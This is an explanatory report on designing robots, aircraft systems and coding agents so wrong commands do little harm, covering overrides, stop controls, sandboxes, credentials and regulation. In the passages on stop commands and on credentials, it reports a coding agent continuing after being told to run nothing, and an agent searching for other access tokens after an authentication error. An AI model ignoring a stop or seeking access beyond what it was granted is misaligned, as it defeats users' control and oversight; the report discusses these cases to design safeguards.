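A missing feature causes trouble because the robot will never follow an order that looks worse than the alternatives under every possible θ. In the search-and-rescue experiment, the controller measured only progress along a route, so it always counted driving up to a sign as failure. Unlike the robot in the model, the controller did not learn from orders, but it also lacked the feature that explained what the operator was doing.

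Milli and colleagues propose a warning sign that a robot's model is wrong. A robot that chooses the θ under which the orders so far are most probable should follow almost every first order. If it disobeys first orders, its model is probably missing a feature, and it should obey until someone corrects the model. The designer of a context check could likewise treat frequent refusals of a new operator's earliest commands as evidence against the check. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience for now.

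These results are averages from simplified simulations. Milli and colleagues tested their robots with ten actions and ten features, where no action affected the next situation and the robot could not ask a question. A positive average does not rule out a single catastrophe. For a command like unlocking SpaceShipTwo's tail, the engineers knew exactly when it was fatal, so an interlock would not have to infer what the copilot wanted.

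### Choosing between obeying and refusing

Designers have several options between obeying every command and refusing the doubtful ones outright:

| Policy | If the command is wrong | If the command is right but looks wrong to the check | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey | Nothing prevents the harm | No cost | The DC-8's spoiler lever |
| Warn or ask | The operator has to notice the problem | A short interruption | Hawaii's missile alert prompt |
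| Delay | The operator has time to reconsider | The action starts late | The 2.5-second pause in emergency departments |
| Refuse, with an override | No harm unless the operator overrides | The action waits until the operator overrides | The drug alert |
| Refuse outright | No harm if the check is right | The action waits until the check allows it | The A320's thrust reversers |

An override is useful only if the operator can use it in time. Let *T* be the time before the refusal causes harm, *n* the time the operator takes to notice the refusal, and *v* the time it takes to override it. The operator can recover if

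*n* + *v* < *T*.

At Dubai, the override was to push the thrust levers forward, which takes about two seconds. But the commander had only about eight seconds and took about 15 to realise that the engines were idling. At Warsaw, the pilot tried the wheel brakes soon after the plane first touched the runway, found that they did not work, and asked the other pilot for help. The pilots noticed the problem quickly but had no override for the spoilers or reversers. In Philadelphia, a telephone call would have taken minutes, yet some patients waited for days.

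A clear message shortens *n*. It should state that the machine has not carried out the command, which condition stopped it, and how the operator can override it. It should also state whether the machine will keep the command or the operator has to give it again. A pop-up window can give a doctor this information, but a pilot a few feet above a runway has no time to read one, so a moving thrust lever or a distinctive sound may be more useful.

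Making *v* very short also has a disadvantage. An operator who misunderstands the situation will use the override to carry out the wrong command, as a driver on the wrong pedal may do by pressing harder. A slower override, such as a call to a pharmacist, adds a second person who may notice the error. It suits decisions that can wait an hour, but not those that must take effect in seconds.

### Should a command to stop ever wait?

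Commands to stop or reduce power have a strong claim to be exempt from checks. An unnecessary stop usually costs little, while a refused stop can cost a life. Suppose that an unnecessary stop costs 20 units and refusing a necessary one costs 1,000. If *p* is the probability that the operator stopped the machine by mistake, refusing makes sense only when

20*p* > 1,000(1 − *p*),

or when *p* is above 98%. Few checks could justify that much confidence in the middle of an emergency.

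A stop control also protects people when the machine misjudges a situation. If a robot doesn't detect that someone is trapped against it, a check that uses the same camera may miss the person too and reject the operator's stop command.

Stopping or reducing power is not always safe. Shutting off the engine brought down two Predators, raising the spoilers made Air Canada 621 drop, and a humanoid without power can fall on someone. For the Emirates crew at Dubai, the safe command was to increase power, and the aircraft blocked it. An exemption only for reductions in power would not have helped them.

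A more useful rule exempts commands that end a dangerous activity, whether they add power or remove it. The machine should accept such a command at once and use its sensors only to choose how to carry it out. A humanoid with working balance can stop its arms immediately and then lower itself to the ground, but it also needs a separate control that can cut the power if the balance system has failed. The rule is harder to apply to the A320's braking devices, because the commands that end a landing safely can destroy the aircraft in flight. The aircraft has to detect whether it is on the ground, and the designer has to weigh the risk of enabling the devices too late on the runway against the risk of enabling them too early in the air.

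Software agents need a stop that does not depend on the model's interpretation. In one of the Cursor sessions, the agent kept going after the user told it to run nothing. A stop button that makes the surrounding software block all further commands would work even if the model kept issuing them. The button could still interrupt a database change halfway through, so the software should be able to undo the unfinished step.

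## Which designs make a wrong command harmless without judging it?

A context check can let a dangerous command through or block a necessary one. Designers can avoid relying on such checks by limiting what any command can do, so the machine doesn't have to judge whether a particular command is right. These limits also make correct commands slower, weaker or less convenient.

### A mistyped command at Amazon

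On the morning of February 28, 2017, Amazon engineers were investigating a slow billing process in S3, a storage service that many websites and apps depend on. At 9:37, one of them ran a command from an established playbook to remove a small number of servers. According to Amazon Web Services' *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption*, the engineer entered one input incorrectly, and the command removed more servers than intended. Some of those servers supported the index that locates every stored object in the region, and others supported the system that allocates space for new objects.

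Both systems needed a full restart, which Amazon had not done in its larger regions for many years. Customers could begin to read their data again after nearly three hours, and S3 was working normally after more than four.

Amazon then changed the tool so that it removes servers more slowly and will not take any subsystem below the minimum capacity it needs. Neither change requires the software to know how many servers the engineer meant to remove.

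Suppose that a system has 1,000 servers and needs 800 of them, and that someone who wants to remove 5 types 500. If the tool removes 10 a minute and a colleague stops it after five minutes, 50 servers are gone. If nobody notices, the tool stops after removing 200. In general, the number lost is the smaller of

*r* × *t* and *N* − *F*,

where *r* is the rate of removal, *t* is the time until someone cancels, *N* is the number of servers and *F* is the minimum. A slow tool without a minimum would eventually remove all 500, while a fast tool with a minimum would remove 200 before anyone could react.

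Amazon treats removing and replacing servers as a core part of running S3, so the slower tool also delays routine work and urgent repairs. It still allows smaller mistakes, such as removing ten healthy servers instead of ten broken ones, because capacity stays well above the minimum.

A restaurant robot could spend five seconds gently raising its arms before a vigorous dance and let any button cancel the dance. A waiter who had pressed the wrong button would see the mistake before the arms moved fast enough to hurt anyone, and one who wanted the dance would probably let it continue.

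The outage also kept Amazon staff from updating each service's status on the public status page for two hours, because the console for updating it depended on S3. They used Twitter and a banner on the page instead. The robot in Shaoxing showed a similar weakness when it kicked the remote out of its operator's hand. A wrong command must not be able to disable the means people have of stopping or repairing the machine.

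### Removing or separating the dangerous mode

The simplest protection is to leave the dangerous mode out. If Haidilao's robot could wave and shake hands but had no vigorous dance, no button press could start one. The restaurant would lose part of its show, even on evenings when the floor was clear.

Reducing the number of buttons can leave the dangerous mode in place. A single "perform" button that lets the software choose between a gentle dance and a vigorous one would simplify the remote, but the robot could still do the vigorous dance beside a table. The waiter could also no longer choose the gentle one.

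A mode that can't be removed can have its own control, with a different location and shape from the others. For example, the European aviation regulator's rules for large aircraft (EASA's *CS 25.1141 Powerplant controls*) list physically separate levers for forward and reverse thrust as one acceptable design. Buttons in a phone app all feel the same, so a restaurant would need a separate physical switch for the dance. Extra controls take up space and cost money.

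Holding down Sellen's pedal helped people remember which mode they were in. A control like this also gives the operator a quick way to stop, because letting go can end the mode. Many handheld controllers for industrial robots have a three-position switch. The robot can move only while the operator holds the switch in the middle position, and it stops if the operator lets go or clenches their hand in alarm.

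A switch that must be held down occupies one of the operator's hands and requires one operator per robot. An operator who finds holding it tiring may tape it down. On a humanoid, releasing the switch must trigger a controlled stop instead of cutting the power.

### Arming and firing

Some machines require one act to arm a dangerous function and another to start it. Aviation regulators define how separate these acts must be. For reverse thrust, EASA requires a movement that is more than a continuation of the pull back to idle. The movement must be obvious to every crew member and possible only once the lever has reached idle.

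The regulator rejects latches that a pilot can "pre-load" by squeezing them early, because the pilot could then pull the lever from forward thrust into reverse in one motion instead of two separate steps. It also rejects designs in which ordinary wear could remove the extra step.

Software can have the same flaw. Many command-line programs ask for confirmation before they delete or install something, but let users answer "yes" in advance by adding an option to the command. If a user adds that option by habit, a single mistaken command takes effect without a second step.

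NASA's *HR-34*, a page from the agency's software engineering handbook, bases the number of commands an operator must give on which systems remain to protect the crew. Disabling a control system takes one command while a backup is available. Once the main system is off, disabling the backup takes two independent commands. The handbook also recommends a prompt asking whether the operator is sure, the kind that failed in Hawaii.

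If a dangerous command requires an arming step and then a second step, the arming step must be harmless by itself. Unlocking SpaceShipTwo's tail was supposed to be harmless until the copilot pulled a second lever, but when he unlocked it at the wrong speed, the force of the air raised the tail without that lever being pulled. Two steps also take longer in an emergency, and with practice an operator may come to perform them as one.

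### Limits on speed, force and reach

A robot can also have limits that stay the same in every mode. The energy of a moving arm is ½*mv*², so halving its speed cuts its energy to a quarter. An arm that strikes like a 3-kilogram weight carries 6 joules at 2 metres per second, but only about 0.09 joules at 0.25 metres per second, a common limit for industrial robots while a person teaches them movements at close range.

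Engineers should enforce the limit in the software or hardware that drives the motors, where the learned policy cannot change it. If the dance mode has its own higher limit, the wrong command raises the limit along with the speed.

A dance at a quarter of a metre per second would be dull to watch, and a strict speed limit on every joint could make a humanoid fall, because it needs fast leg movements to recover its balance. The designer could slow only the arms, but a fall would still be dangerous. If the 47-kilogram H1 fell and its centre of mass dropped by 0.7 metres, it would release about 320 joules, more than 50 times the energy of the fast arm.

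Limiting a robot's reach keeps it away from people. At a 2025 trade show, Agility Robotics demonstrated Digit moving containers in a confined area (Tech Briefs, 2025). A fence protects visitors whichever mode the robot is in, but it also prevents the robot from shaking hands with a guest. Melonee Wise, then Agility's chief product officer, said at the show that wheeled warehouse robots stay safe mainly by avoiding contact, whereas a humanoid is valuable because it can touch and handle things.

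### Sandboxes, credentials and undo

A sandbox similarly limits what a coding agent can reach. An agent that can write only to a copy of the project can't delete the user's home directory, however badly it misreads an instruction. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. That inconvenience is presumably one reason people switch to modes without checks.

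The user can protect a database on another server by restricting the agent's credentials, the passwords or access tokens that determine what it may do on other systems. If the agent's token can change only the test database, a command to change the live database fails even in a mode with no checks.

In one internal incident at Anthropic, an agent attempted to migrate a production database, which means changing how it is organised. In another, an agent got an authentication error partway through a task and began searching files and settings for other tokens it might use. A narrow token therefore gives little protection if the user has left a broader one where the agent can find it. Someone also has to issue and renew the separate tokens, and work stops when a task legitimately needs more access.

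Wrong commands will sometimes run, and undo lets people reverse their effects. In auto mode, Claude Code lets agents edit project files without a review, partly because developers can inspect the changes through version control. Version control also lets developers restore earlier versions, but it cannot restore a file that nobody saved to the project's history or recall an email.

For a database, the loss from a wrong command depends on the age of the last backup. If a mistake is equally likely at any time, it erases an average of 30 minutes of work with hourly backups and 12 hours with daily backups, and restoring the data takes additional time. Frequent backups use more storage, and they preserve data that someone may have had good reason to delete, such as a customer's personal records. The agent's credentials must also not allow it to delete the backups, or a mistaken cleanup could remove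 both the database and its backups.

### When one belief defeats two barriers

Designers often combine these protections, and simple multiplication makes the combination look very safe. Suppose that an operator gives a dangerous command once in 1,000 times, and that a barrier fails to stop such a command once in 100 times. If the failures are independent, the probability of an accident is

1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000.

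A restaurant that started 20 routines a day would have one accident in about 14 years.

Now suppose the barrier is an arming switch that the same waiter has to turn. A waiter who wrongly believes that the button starts a gentle greeting, and that every greeting requires the switch, will turn the switch and then press the button. The same mistaken beliefs lead to both actions, so the switch provides no protection here.

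As with a second person's approval, the result depends on how often one false belief defeats both protections. If *c* is that share of wrong commands, the probability of an accident per command is

1/1,000 × [*c* + (1 − *c*)/100].

| Share of wrong commands with a shared false belief (*c*) | Accident rate | Average time between accidents at 20 commands a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 100,000 | 14 years |
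| 1% | 1 in 50,000 | 7 years |
| 5% | 1 in 17,000 | 2 years and 4 months |
| 20% | 1 in 4,800 | 8 months |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 50 days |

When *c* is 5%, halving it reduces accidents by about 42%, while making the barrier ten times as reliable reduces them by only about 14%. The designer should therefore look for a barrier that the operator's belief cannot affect, such as a limit on motor speed, before buying a better switch.

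NASA (2023) gives a mechanical example in its technical requirements for crewed spacecraft. Engineers may install several different backup systems, but if the power for all of them runs through one conduit, a single cut disables them all. In the restaurant example, the waiter's false belief is the shared point of failure.

A barrier can also break without anyone noticing. Suppose an arming switch fails about once a year in a way that leaves the dance permanently armed. If staff test the switch monthly, it will be broken for about half a month each year, or 4% of the time, which is four times the failure rate in the calculation above. Daily tests would reduce the broken time to about 0.14%.

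### What the rules require of spacecraft and aircraft

NASA requires crewed spacecraft on its missions to tolerate at least one inadvertent operator action without a catastrophe. Engineers must verify this with a human error analysis, which may show that the craft needs to tolerate two or more such actions. "Operator" includes people in control centres on the ground. The craft must also tolerate an inadvertent action after any single system failure, such as a broken interlock.

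The requirement applies less clearly to a deliberate but mistaken command. NASA's definition of human error includes performing a prescribed action at the wrong time, which would cover the early unlocking on SpaceShipTwo. But the requirement refers to "inadvertent" actions, and the copilot meant to move the handles.

The agency doesn't count emergency equipment towards a spacecraft's tolerance of failures, because a fire extinguisher cannot prevent the fire and may not put it out. By the same reasoning, an emergency stop would not make a restaurant robot tolerant of a wrong command, since the robot might hit someone before a waiter reached the button.

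*Reverse thrust and propeller pitch settings below the flight regime*, a rule in the US Code of Federal Regulations whose text dates from 1967, covers reverse thrust and propeller settings meant only for the ground. It requires a lock or stop at the lever's flight idle position and a separate action to move past it. This protects against accidental use, but a pilot who wants the setting in flight can still select it.

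In the late 1980s and 1990s, some turboprop crews moved the levers below flight idle in the air, by accident or on purpose. The FAA's *Reverse Thrust and Propeller Pitch Settings Below the Flight Regime*, a draft guide for manufacturers, explains that in some cases all the engines lost thrust, and in others the crew lost control of the aircraft. More training, warning placards and stronger wording in the manuals did not stop these events, so the FAA ordered lockouts on several models.

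Europe already requires large aircraft to prevent pilots from selecting a setting outside its approved conditions, whether by accident or on purpose, and forbids an override. The US regulator proposed a similar rule on June 26, 2026, according to AVweb's *FAA Proposes Part 25 Certification Updates*. It later extended the comment period and had not issued a final rule by mid-September.

The argument for the change compares human error with mechanical failure. Manufacturers can meet the existing safety rules by showing that a jet's thrust reverser will deploy unexpectedly less than once in a billion flight hours. The FAA considered it inappropriate for a single pilot action to cause the same event. Robert Sumwalt had made the same comparison after the SpaceShipTwo accident.

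The new lockouts would be context checks as well as barriers, with the same weakness that delayed braking at Warsaw. Some aircraft float just above a wet runway and their wheels may not spin up immediately, so the lockout can block the propeller setting that helps them stop. The FAA suggests adding a radar altimeter or combining several sensors, but would not allow an override.

A broader US regulation, *Installed systems and equipment for use by the flightcrew* (eCFR), requires cockpit equipment, "to the extent practicable", to help crews manage errors that designers can reasonably expect. It excludes malicious and reckless acts and errors of skill in flying by hand. Helping crews manage an error can mean showing it to them or letting them reverse it, so the rule doesn't require single-error tolerance. It also requires equipment to behave predictably and unambiguously, which is directly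 relevant to mode confusion.

### What applies to restaurant robots and coding agents

The spacecraft and aircraft rules do not apply to either machine. The most relevant law for a restaurant humanoid is the European Union's machinery law, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). It replaces an older directive starting on January 20, 2027. It defines machinery as a powered assembly of linked parts, at least one of which moves, joined for a specific application. It excludes amusement-park equipment and research machines for temporary use in laboratories, but a robot that entertains diners fits neither exclusion well.

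A manufacturer can't easily avoid the law by selling the robot without its dance software, because the legal definition includes machines that lack only the software for an application the manufacturer foresaw. If someone later uploads a routine the manufacturer didn't foresee, and it creates a hazard that calls for new guards, the upload may count as a substantial modification. Exhibitors may show a noncompliant robot at trade fairs if they label it clearly, but they must protect people during demonstrations.

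Under the European Union's essential requirements for machinery, a machine whose modes need different protective measures must have a selector that people can lock in each position, with one clearly identified mode per position. Restricting certain functions to certain operators is an acceptable alternative, so a manager's code for the vigorous dance might satisfy the requirement. The code would prevent many accidental presses but not a context mismatch.

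ISO 10218, the international standard for industrial robots, has similar provisions for mode selection. ISO published a new edition in 2025, but Wise said the same year that existing standards did not cover humanoid safety. A separate standard for robots that must actively balance, ISO 25785-1, was still in development. Its working title refers to industrial robots, so it may not cover one that entertains restaurant guests. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and also found that standards lagged behind the technology.

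The EU's AI Act adds duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system and stop it safely. Article 15 requires the system to be as resilient as possible to errors, including those arising from its interaction with people. An amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems in sensitive fields such as employment and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. For AI in regulated products such as machinery, the law firm COBALT gives the date as August 2, 2028. The amendment also changed the machinery regulation, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). This may affect how the two laws apply to robots.

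AI in a product generally counts as high-risk only if the product needs an outside assessment and the AI either serves a safety function or is itself the regulated product. Articles 14 and 15 might therefore cover a network that detects people and stops the robot's arms, but not one that makes the robot dance. A manufacturer that added a learned context check could take on legal duties that a competitor without one avoided.

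An ordinary coding agent is not machinery, because it has no moving parts, and writing software is not on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. Articles 14 and 15 could apply if a company supplied an agent as a safety component for critical infrastructure, such as an electricity grid.

| Rule | Restaurant humanoid | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| NASA's requirement on inadvertent action | No | No |
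| US aircraft rules on reverse thrust and crew error | No | No |
| EU machinery regulation | Yes, if someone sells it or puts it into service in the EU | No, unless someone sells it separately as a safety component for machinery |
| ISO 10218 | Not written for humanoids | No |
| ISO 25785-1 | Uncertain, and unfinished in 2025 | No |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 15 | Possibly, from August 2028 | Only in high-risk uses, generally from December 2027 |

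None of the binding rules in the table applies to the Haidilao robot, because it performs in California. General US law on workplace safety and defective products applies, but it has no specific rule on how staff should select a humanoid's mode.
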